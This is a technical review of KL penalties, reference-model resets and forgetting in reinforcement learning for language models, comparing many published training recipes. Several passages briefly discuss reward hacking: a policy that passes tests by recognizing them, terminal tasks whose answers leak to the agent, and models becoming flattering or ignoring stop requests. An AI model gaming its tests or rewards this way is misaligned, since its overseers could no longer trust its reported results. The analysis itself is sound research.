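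*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, used a KL coefficient β of 0.04. DeepSeek trained an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model, and the paper describes a KL penalty as the standard way to limit over-optimization of the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described a run, called R1-Zero, that started from a pretrained base model and took its rewards from programs that checked answers. β was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so each reference was used for less than 4% of it.

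Values of β from different papers are rarely comparable, but these two come from the same algorithm, with the same reward normalization and k3 estimator. DeepSeek had therefore weakened the penalty about fortyfold and begun updating the reference model before the best-known recipes without a penalty appeared.

Three of those date from March 2025. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trained the base version of Qwen2.5-32B. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes two normalization steps from GRPO, and set β to 0 throughout. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used PPO and removed the KL term from both the reward and the loss. In May, the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also settled on β = 0.

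Some recipes kept the penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate R1, lists two, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that did so and also reported substantial gains. But Wolfe's *GRPO++*, an overview of fixes to GRPO that draws on Olmo 3 among others, notes that all the work it covers omits the term. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also set the penalty's coefficient β to 0 in *Tmax*, where they trained agents that work in a computer terminal. Lambert reports that GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no penalty toward a reference model either.

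| Date | Recipe | Penalty toward a reference | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | *DeepSeekMath* | β = 0.04, toward the instruction-tuned starting model | Limits over-optimization of a reward model |
| Jan 2025 | *DeepSeek-R1* | β = 0.001, toward a copy replaced every 400 steps | Balances exploration and stability |
| Mar 2025 | *DAPO* | None | Reasoning models can move far from their start |
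| Mar 2025 | *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | None | A checker stays accurate; saves memory and computation |
| Mar 2025 | *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | None | Best scores and stability in its own test |
| May 2025 | *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | None | The penalty pulled the policy back and scores stalled |
| 2026 | GLM-5, according to Lambert | None | Faster improvement during RL |
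| Up to 2026 | Kimi K2 to K3, according to Lambert | None | The lecture gives no reason |
| June 2026 | Ivison and colleagues | None | A small penalty lowered reward |

The evidence for removing the KL penalty is weaker than the length of this list suggests. Among the 2025 recipes in the table, only Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork directly compare training with and without it, each using a 7-billion-parameter model. *DAPO* adds its techniques one at a time and reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rises from 30% to 50%, but removing the penalty isn't one of the steps. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, simply adopts the removal from DAPO. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* cites Open-Reasoner-Zero for the suggestion that removal might improve performance.

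### How far the model has to move

*DAPO* argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model without taking it far from where it began, but that training for long chains of thought can take the policy much further. It concludes that the KL penalty is unnecessary for this kind of training. However, a policy that moves far without a penalty may not need to move that far. *DeepSeek-R1* also observes that the policy can move far over thousands of training steps, but it keeps the penalty and updates the reference model.

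A better argument is that the penalty discourages long reasoning. Accuracy alone can require very little KL. If the reference writes a correct answer once in a thousand attempts, the policy can learn to write it every time with a KL of 6.9 nats, which is a penalty of 0.007 at β = 0.001. Long reasoning can produce a much larger KL, since every token adds to the total. If the policy's text diverges from the reference by 0.05 nats per token, the KL is 50 nats for a 1,000-token solution and 500 for a 10,000-token solution. If the penalty is part of the reward, the longer solution loses an extra 0.45 at β = 0.001, so it is worth writing only if it raises the chance of success by at least 45 percentage points.

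*DeepSeek-R1* objects that the usual PPO penalty may unintentionally discourage long responses. GRPO's token-by-token penalty doesn't discourage length in the same way, because the decision to keep writing isn't penalized for divergence at later tokens. But it still pulls the probability of ending the response toward the reference model's, which could keep answers short if the reference model writes short ones. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s test, response length grew more and average benchmark scores were higher without a KL term than with one in the reward or the loss.

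Longer responses don't always contain better reasoning, though. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* points out that GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a weaker correction per token than a short one. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained without this division and GRPO's other normalization step, wrong answers became much shorter and reward still rose. Some of the growth in length that a KL penalty holds back may therefore be padding.

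### What a checker protects against

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also gives the strongest reason for dropping the penalty. In RLHF, the penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate. A program that compares a final answer with the known one is just as accurate on unusual responses, so the policy can move any distance from its starting point without making the reward less accurate.

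DeepSeek's choices fit this reasoning. It used no neural reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. A later stage of R1's training included preference-based rewards for general requests, but only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, since more steps led to reward hacking. That stage kept most of the earlier settings, presumably including the KL coefficient β = 0.001. If so, DeepSeek limited reward hacking by using these rewards only briefly rather than by relying on the KL penalty.

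The protection a checker gives depends on how well it is written. Ivison and colleagues had GPT 5.6 Sol review 14,601 automatically generated terminal tasks. The model flagged 76.4% for tests too weak to confirm that the agent had done the task, and another 10.9% for leaving the answer or the tests where the agent could find them. The researchers had the model repair what it could and dropped the remaining faulty tasks. Training on the repaired set gave a score of 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of terminal skills, compared with 59.8% for the original set. They improved the checker instead of bringing back the penalty, and that is probably the better fix when the checker can be improved. But a "verifiable" reward can still be wrong, because the term only describes how the reward is computed.

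Some developers now omit the KL penalty even when the reward comes from a model. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to check mathematical proofs, using GRPO without the penalty. Another language model supplied the reward by grading each attempt on a four-level scale. The argument that accurate checkers make the penalty unnecessary doesn't cover this case, although a judge that compares attempts with a known verdict is harder to exploit than one that scores general quality.

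The argument also leaves out the penalty's other purpose, preserving what the model could already do. A perfect mathematics checker does not test whether the policy can still translate or summarize. *APO* (2025) trained models that take images as well as text. The model without a penalty was better at reasoning for most of the run but declined late in training, while the penalized model kept improving. The penalized model was consistently ahead on general benchmarks.

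### Where the penalty still makes sense

These reasons mostly don't apply to RLHF and other general-purpose stages. Their rewards usually come from learned models, which the policy can exploit. The prompts cover many abilities, but the reward measures only some of them. Chat training also depends less on the model developing a new way of writing, so keeping it near a well-behaved reference restricts it less. A developer can therefore reasonably use no penalty for mathematics and a positive β for conversation.

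Interconnects' *Recent reasoning research* agreed that RL on a base model doesn't need the penalty, because the model has to change a great deal to become a reasoner, but suggested that the penalty could still help when RL with a checker starts from an instruction-tuned model. Practice hasn't followed this distinction closely. Skywork started from a model already fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and Ivison and colleagues started most runs from Qwen 3.5 models that could already use tools, but both set β = 0.

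### The cost of a second model

Keeping a reference model available uses memory and computation. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter reference takes up 64 gigabytes. Scoring a response with it requires about a third as much computation as a training step on the same response.

Removing the reference model saves memory and computation, but that saving is weak evidence about what the penalty does. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a system that loads the reference only for the scoring phase and then moves it out of GPU memory, so it doesn't take up space throughout training. Generating long responses, rather than scoring them, is often the slowest part of a run.

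Keeping a reference model takes almost no extra memory when training changes only a small set of added parameters, because switching them off gives the reference model back. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, trained three small instruction-tuned models this way. They did the opposite of DAPO, removing PPO's clip and keeping the KL term. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 38.3% on five English mathematics tests, compared with 37.3% for ordinary GRPO. The training set had only 1,800 grade-school problems and responses were limited to 512 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about long runs.

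### Training with and without it

The claim that the penalty slows learning has the most experimental support. Skywork trained its 7-billion-parameter model with β = 0.001 and then continued from that checkpoint twice, once with the same β and once without the penalty. In the penalized run, the KL from the original model fell quickly toward zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 barely improved.

The objective alone doesn't explain this, since a β that small puts the optimum very far from the reference. More likely, the reward's gradient was weak or noisy at that stage, so the KL term's small but steady pull toward the reference outweighed it. Skywork's test also used k3 in the loss, so it is weaker evidence about a reverse-KL penalty in the reward.

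*Kevin* (2025) found something similar when training a model to write GPU code over several rounds of revision. When the model began to produce repetitive nonsense, its developers tried a penalty with β = 0.001, but reward plateaued. A tighter cap on the size of each gradient step worked better. Developers who keep the penalty can also benefit from smaller values. Zhang and colleagues, using their corrected version of the penalty, got better results at β = 0.0001 than at 0.001.

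The KL penalty may make little difference in shorter training runs. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and averaged its accuracy over five sets of mathematics problems. The average was 41.5% before training, 53.4% after training with the penalty and 54.0% after training without it. On the AIME problems, the model trained with the penalty scored 13.9%, against 13.6% without it. Responses averaged fewer than 800 tokens with or without the penalty, and the paper takes the small gap in accuracy as a sign that the policy hadn't moved far from its base model.

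In several experiments, keeping the penalty helped. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training easily collapsed without the penalty, and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that its type of problem may be unusual in this respect. The 4-billion-parameter model in the FRPO experiments also did much better with the usual penalty than with none.

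*Where to Look* (2026) shows what a KL penalty does when the training is harmful. The model had to move through a scene to a given viewpoint, and it succeeded 24.8% of the time before RL, 15.0% after RL with β = 0.05, and 9.4% with β = 0.01. RL also made it worse at stopping at the right time. The larger β did better only because it limited how much the policy learned from a bad signal, and skipping this RL stage would have been better still.

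*Ring-Zero* (2026), which scales RL from a base model up to a trillion parameters, reports the most relevant counterexample for large systems. In a test on a smaller model, training without a KL penalty let the probabilities from the training and inference engines drift apart until the reward crashed, while training with the penalty remained stable. Because the immediate failure was a mismatch between engines, limiting how far the model moved from the sampling policy might also have prevented it. The test compared only one penalty with none, so it can't show whether that would have worked.

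### TMax and the cost of stability

Terminal agents are a demanding test because their episodes are long and failures are common. Ivison and colleagues allowed up to 64 tool calls and 65,536 tokens per episode, and let training run up to four steps ahead of sampling. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. According to Lambert, a co-author, training became more unstable once episodes passed 10 model turns, but there was no instability below five.

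The team tried a small KL penalty. Lambert reports that it made collapse less severe but lowered reward, so the final recipe left it out. The lecture gives no figures for either effect, so it is hard to judge whether the milder collapse was worth the lost reward.

Other changes stabilized training in place of the penalty. The team used DPPO, which limits distance from the sampling policy, and computed the model's final layer at higher precision so that the two engines agreed more closely. It also sampled 32 responses per task, after finding that groups of eight collapsed sooner. Fixing unreliable infrastructure mattered more than the researchers expected, and could allow smooth training to 1,000 steps instead of a collapse at 300. With β = 0, the 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its score on AIME problems, which it wasn't trained on,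 rose from 72.2% to 93.3% when it could use the terminal. Even without the anchor, the gains evidently extended beyond the training tasks, though neither test measures conversation or safety.

The team's method of choosing final models may favor β = 0. It evaluated checkpoints every 100 steps and reported the one that did best on Terminal-Bench Lite. A run that improves quickly and then collapses is therefore judged by its best checkpoint, and a penalized run that improves slowly gets no credit for avoiding collapse. This rule makes sense for someone who wants the best agent from a 500-step run, but a developer planning a much longer run would care more about the penalty's effect on collapse.

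### Does Kimi use a KL penalty?

Published descriptions of Moonshot's Kimi recipes appear to conflict. Lambert says that the recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute say that most open pipelines, including Kimi's, have a term that resembles the reverse KL.

Lambert's "no KL penalty" is accurate for the reference model but too broad if it includes every KL-like term. Kimi K2.5's loss has a squared log-ratio penalty that compares the policy with the version that generated the samples. This penalty is the k2 estimator up to a constant, so on fresh samples it acts like a reverse KL. According to Interconnects, the earlier Kimi k1.5 used a form of policy mirror descent. Such methods penalize distance from the policy at the start of each round, which changes from one round to the next. Neither penalty anchors the model to a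 fixed reference.

A printed formula can also mislead by including a KL term that has no effect in training. *DeepTool* (2026), a recipe for reasoning with tools, includes a KL term toward the reference policy in its GRPO loss but lists the term's coefficient as 0.0. The paper's appendix also describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the reference policy, although clipping limits distance from the sampling policy. Readers have to check both the KL coefficient and which model supplies the probabilities in the denominator of the clipped ratio to tell whether a recipe anchors its model.

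### What closed laboratories do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the β, the reference model or the update rule used to train their current models. OpenAI described its penalty in the 2022 InstructGPT paper, but that recipe predates its reasoning models. In 2025, *DAPO* criticized both OpenAI's account of o1 and DeepSeek's R1 report for concealing key technical details. DeepSeek gave the value of β only in a later version of the R1 report.

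The trend in open recipes is weak evidence about closed ones. Most of the comparisons above used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and a single kind of task. A lab that trains one model on mathematics, software, conversation and safety at once has more abilities to preserve and relies more on learned rewards, both of which favor keeping a penalty for at least part of training. It can also build better checkers and more stable infrastructure, which reduce the need for a penalty. Outsiders can't settle the question by measuring the KL, which requires token probabilities from both the released model and its starting checkpoint.

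## How far RL moves a model when there is no penalty

With β at 0, a run could in principle end at any policy that earns the reward, but most published runs stay much closer to their starting model than they have to. Researchers disagree about how strongly on-policy sampling keeps a model near its starting point, and nearly all their measurements use prompts like those in the training data.

### Reweighting the policy's own samples

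RL can reinforce only what the policy samples, so it won't reinforce a solution that the policy writes once in a billion attempts. Sampling a solution isn't always enough, either. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems that models failed to learn even though some attempts earned a reward.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the answers in its training data. If the data contains only the rarer of the two solutions, which the starting model gives 10% of the time, a policy that matches the data has a KL of ln 10 = 2.30 nats from that model. If the data contains only the one-in-a-billion solution, the KL is 20.7 nats. A policy that only stops giving wrong answers keeps the 3-to-1 ratio between the two solutions and has a KL of 0.92 nats.

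Shenfeld and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem for pass/fail rewards. They describe training as two alternating steps:

qₜ = the always-correct distribution q with the lowest KL(q || πₜ)

πₜ₊₁ = the representable policy π with the lowest KL(qₜ || π).

The distribution qₜ is the current policy with its wrong answers removed. By the theorem, the alternation converges to the policy closest to the starting model, in reverse KL, among the always-correct policies the model can represent.

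The proof assumes a finite set of responses and an exponential family of policies, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing constant. The paper acknowledges that neural networks don't generally form such a family. The proof also requires every policy to give every response nonzero probability, and at least one policy to be always correct. Unless every response is correct, both conditions can hold only in the limit.

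A larger gap is that ordinary policy gradient doesn't complete the second step. It moves slightly toward qₜ and then samples again, and the drift that Sinha and colleagues analyzed builds up over these updates. The policy above, with one adjustable score for each solution and one for failure, is an example. When exact gradient training reaches a success rate of 98.7%, the more common solution makes up 95% of correct answers, up from 75%. The KL is 0.99 nats, compared with 0.84 for a policy with the same success rate and the original 3-to-1 ratio. RL therefore misses the closest policy with that success rate, but the difference is small because the solution it favors was already common.

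### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues compared unpenalized RL with SFT on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and on a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model that had to pick up a can. Both methods used the same prompts, with dozens of settings for each. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, instruction following and programming. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss on these benchmarks. When SFT reached similar accuracy, it lost older abilities, most sharply in the mathematics runs.

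Finding out what drives forgetting took hundreds of runs, so the researchers switched from language models to a small image classifier. Given a handwritten digit, the classifier had to name any digit with the same parity, so there were many equally correct ways to answer. The researchers measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing. A curve fitted to the forward KL, measured on the digit task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The reverse KL explained 93%, and the best measure of how far the parameters moved explained 58%. For the language models, the forward KL explained 71%.

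They also computed the correct labels that were closest to the original classifier's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL did, which suggests that forgetting depends more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

RL might forget less than SFT because it trains on the policy's own answers, or because it also learns from wrong ones. On the chemistry task, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, which learned from right and wrong answers written by other models, behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore came from training on the policy's own answers.

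*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the largest Llama model was trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, SFT raised its Countdown score by 25.5 percentage points but lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 points. GRPO raised the Countdown score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Those GRPO runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05, but removing the penalty (β = 0) gave a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. The penalty was therefore mostly not responsible for preserving older abilities in these short runs, which made only two passes over the data.

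Their other results fit the KL account less well. Across models, tasks and methods, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was 0.52. A KL that accompanies serious forgetting on one task may be harmless on another. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points with a KL of 3.0 after SFT on general-knowledge questions, but only 0.9 points with a KL of 34.9 after GRPO on Countdown.

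The 14-point loss is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. That SFT run used the starting model's correct answers, which are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so the model should have forgotten little. It probably learned those particular answers instead of the distribution they came from, because it trained for two passes on at most five saved answers per question. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused much less forgetting.

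### Why a mode-seeking update can forget less

These results seem to contradict the usual description of the two KL directions, which implies that RL should cause more forgetting than SFT. SFT minimizes the forward KL from its data to the policy, while penalized RL minimizes a reverse KL, which allows the policy to concentrate on one peak, or mode, and lose the others.

Chen and colleagues simulated a target distribution with an old peak representing existing knowledge and a new peak representing the task being learned. A policy with a single peak had to move away from the old peak to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak under the reverse KL and 0.64 under the forward KL, as the usual description predicts.

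The order reversed when the policy had two peaks, which more closely resembles a language model with many kinds of behavior. Under the reverse KL, the spare peak moved to the new target and the old one stayed largely intact. Under the forward KL, the policy also moved probability from the old peak to the new target, and lost 0.12 of the old overlap for the same gain. However, RL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was further away.

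The simulation explains unpenalized runs only by analogy. Lambert notes that RL is exactly a reverse-KL minimization only with a KL penalty, although on-policy sampling favors solutions near the starting model even without one.

### KL in an unpenalized run

Lambert shows a GRPO run from the base version of the open model OLMo-2-7B with no KL penalty (β = 0). Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy. The KL may have leveled off partly because GRPO gives no gradient when every response in a group earns the same reward, so problems the policy always solves stop contributing to updates. But nothing in the objective pulls the policy back toward the reference, and one run can't show that the KL has an upper limit.

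RL also tends to change the model's predictions at only a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) used AIME 2024 problems to compare the next-token distributions of 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models before and after RL. More than 83% of token positions had almost no divergence with DAPO, which has no KL penalty, and more than 98% had almost none with SimpleRL, a more restrictive recipe. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) similarly describes RL's contribution as a few decisions that the base model would not make.

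The response-level KL can be large even when few positions change. If 17% of the positions in a 5,000-token solution change by an average of 0.05 nats, the total is about 42 nats.

### Whether RL goes beyond the base model

If RL only reweights what a model already writes, it might make the model more reliable without letting it solve anything new. A language model gives every response some probability, so what it can solve has to be judged within a realistic number of attempts. The standard measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A problem with a 1% success rate per attempt counts as solved 92% of the time at k = 256.

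In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per problem (k), depending on the test. The RL models were ahead at k = 1, but the starting models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at k = 128.

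They also followed one GRPO run without a KL penalty, starting from Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives the percentage of competition problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, k = 1 | Training problems, k = 256 | New problems, k = 1 | New problems, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

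Single-attempt accuracy rose much more than coverage fell, and most of the drop in coverage on new problems came after step 150. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made coverage, measured by pass@128, much lower.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, counted the questions each model gained and lost after RL, allowing up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some puzzles. Of 3,404 questions, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model, from the recipe that settled on β = 0, solved 26 that its starting model never did and failed to solve 86 that its starting model had solved. ProRL, whose training included a KL penalty and reference resets, gained 48 and lost 175 in its second version.

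Chance accounts for some of this turnover. A model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all 8,192 attempts in a given sample. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

SFT can solve more problems than RL when the model gets many attempts. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, an RL method, using the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same dataset. On Minerva, DAPO beat SFT with one attempt, 40.8% to 36.0%, but with 256 attempts SFT reached 66.9%, the starting model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. Yue and colleagues likewise found that training on a stronger model's solutions raised the whole pass@k curve. Outside data can therefore introduce new solutions, but it also makes SFT forget more.

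### Replies and newer results

One objection is that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 23% of the problems at k = 256, 64% at k = 1,024 and nearly all at k = 8,192. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, a 2025 reply to the pass@k results, required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, and found that RL then helped at every k.

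Guessing can't be the whole explanation. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for five of six problems, and the RL model for four of six. They also saw the curves cross in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Others reply that the RL runs were too short.

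Results from 2026 identify conditions under which RL does add something. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) builds on the fact that errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a 20-step problem about once in 27,000 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds about once in eight attempts. It could already do every step before the practice, but it almost never completed the full solution.

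*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool. On questions that required one search to build on another, RL gained a net four questions, while SFT on matched data lost four. RL added nothing on pure reasoning. These counts are small and come from a single model.

Coverage can also fall while a model learns to solve new problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that ordinary training made some unsolved ones solvable within 256 attempts, but losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's, while updates on problems the model already solved more often could lower it. This suggests that the narrowing comes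 largely from continued training on easy problems, so developers may be able to avoid much of it by choosing training problems differently.

How far RL moves a model also depends on the reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to produce a target output that it initially wrote about 0.5% of the time. Rewarding only the finished output failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%. At 0.5%, the base model had a 72% chance of producing the output at least once in 256 attempts, so the result is better evidence that RL can make rare behavior more frequent than that it can create new behavior.

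Skills that the model lacks altogether are harder to teach with RL. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on basic data-structure skills transferred only weakly to tasks that required an operation the model hadn't practiced.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the answer to this dispute depends on the base model. If the model can already sample full solutions, RL amplifies them. If it has only the component skills, the difficulty is combining them. If it lacks those skills, it has to acquire them first. Qu tested this only on synthetic tasks with three small models, but it fits most of the results above. It may also explain why the size of the effect varies so much between teams. *What Broke & Why* (2026), one team's account of its own RL training, reports a gain of only about two points on the first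 attempt and a loss of about three points in best-of-64 coverage.

### Closeness on other prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on prompts from the new task. On other tasks they mainly measured benchmark accuracy, which can stay the same while a model becomes more flattering or less likely to stop when told. They also compared the model's internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training. Similarity to the starting model, where 1 means identical, was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. This is some evidence that RL changes the model's processing of unrelated text less than SFT does, but it doesn't measure how the model's output probabilities changed.

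On-policy sampling does not directly protect the model's behavior on those other prompts. An update reweights responses to the training prompts, and its effect on other prompts depends on the parameters that all prompts share. The insecure-code experiments that Marks and colleagues cite show how far the effects of narrow training can spread, but the reported cases don't establish how often on-policy RL has such broad effects.

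Low forgetting is also weak evidence that a model is still predictor-like. The theorem's ideal end point is the reference model conditioned on success. In the earlier programming example, the reference writes code that recognizes the tests ten times as often as it writes a real solution, so the closest policy that always passes would cheat 91% of the time. That policy could still score as well as the reference on every knowledge benchmark.

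## Whether anchoring holds as training runs lengthen

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference model restrains the policy more as training goes on, because the pull toward the reference grows with distance while the remaining gains in reward usually shrink. Developers of long runs therefore replace the reference from time to time, let it gradually follow the policy, or drop the penalty. All three weaken the anchor to the starting model.

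In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on chat prompts and on programming problems. With a fixed KL penalty, the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both leveled off early. With no constraint, the reward rose for a while and then collapsed as the divergence spiked.

### What a reference reset does

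A reference reset replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. Zhang and colleagues also update their reference periodically and say they do so to let the policy move well away from its first checkpoint.

Suppose training converges before every reset. The first round ends at the reward-tilted reference, which is proportional to ρ(y)·exp(r(y)/β). That policy becomes the reference for the second round, which multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/β) again. After m rounds the policy is proportional to

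ρ(y) · exp( m · r(y)/β ),

where ρ is still the first reference. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, derive this result. A single run with the first reference and a coefficient of β/m has the same optimum. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 26 references in turn at β = 0.001, so 26 converged rounds would have led to the optimum of a fixed penalty with β of about 0.00004.

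The table tracks a question that the first reference model answers correctly 1% of the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and β = 0.5.

| Converged rounds | Success rate | KL from that round's reference, in nats | KL from the first reference, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 | 4.56 |

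By the fifth round, the KL in the training objective is only 0.02 nats, but the policy is 4.56 nats from where it began. If a training log records only the first number, the policy looks firmly anchored.

With pass/fail rewards, the last column can't exceed ln 100, or 4.61 nats, however many rounds follow, because the ideal limit is still the first reference conditioned on success. With graded rewards, repeated resets lead toward a policy that gives only the single best answer. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the first reference and earn rewards of 0.9 and 1. At β = 0.1, a fixed reference leaves the better answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, however long training lasts. If the reference is reset after each converged round, the better answer is 22,000 times as likely after ten rounds.

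### Rounds that don't converge

In practice, each round of training stops well short of convergence and also causes changes that the reward doesn't encourage. With a fixed reference, the KL penalty keeps pushing the model to undo these changes. Resetting the reference to the current model makes them part of the new reference, so the penalty then discourages the model from undoing them.

For example, suppose the first reference writes two correct solutions in a ratio of 3 to 1, and chance and the drift toward common answers double that ratio in every round. After ten resets the ratio is about 3,000 to 1, and nothing in the objective pushes it back toward 3 to 1. The limit of 4.61 nats also no longer applies. A policy that always gives one correct answer that the first reference wrote once in 10,000 attempts is 9.2 nats from that reference.

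Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, reach a similar conclusion in a simplified model where the policy first picks a strategy and then carries it out. If the KL term shrinks toward zero but never vanishes, the policy ends up as the starting model restricted to the strategies that training supports. With no KL term, it collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start.

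After 200 steps of GRPO on mathematics, the average number of distinct strategies Qwen3-14B-Base used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in 16 samples from the base model. The experiment compared different training data and base models, not different KL penalties, so we can't tell from it how much narrowing would have been prevented by anchoring to a fixed reference model.

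### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

Resets and a weaker penalty have the same ideal end point, but training may reach it more easily with one than with the other. Huang and colleagues analyze how often a policy writes a best response during training. Suppose the best response earns 1 and has a probability of 17%, a runner-up earns 0.9 and has 60%, and 23 worthless responses have 1% each. If each response has its own adjustable score, a small step along the exact gradient raises the average reward but makes the best response less likely. The runner-up's score rises faster because that response is more common, so it gains probability at the expense of all the others, including the best.

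In one constructed problem, the starting model writes a best response at least one time in six, but training makes that response exponentially rare before it recovers. This is called coverage collapse. A KL penalty toward the starting model doesn't help. The penalty has to be weak to allow a nearly optimal policy, and a weak penalty pushes back strongly only after most of the collapse has happened.

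With resets, every round can use a strong penalty, because each round needs only a small improvement. Huang and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average reward is within

β · ln(2C) / T

of the maximum, where C is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best response. On most prompts, every policy along the way also writes best responses at least half as often as the starting model did.

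The proof requires each round to end very close to its optimum. For C = 6 and ten rounds, the allowed error is about 0.000008 nats per round. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four gradient steps per round. Their full guarantees, which include the number of training steps, cover only policies that train weights on top of frozen features. The theorem is a good reason to test resets with a strong penalty, but it doesn't prove that existing recipes avoid coverage collapse.

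### ProRL and its successors

Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025) made reference resets well known. According to Huang and colleagues, *ProRL* found that the KL penalty toward a fixed reference could come to dominate the loss and slow the policy's updates, so it reset the reference periodically.

Resets did not keep the model improving indefinitely. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had plateaued after 3,000 steps of the second version of ProRL, and continued training it in separate runs with either the original 16 responses per prompt or 512. The table gives the resulting benchmark scores.

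| Responses per prompt | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 134 | 123 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| 512 | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

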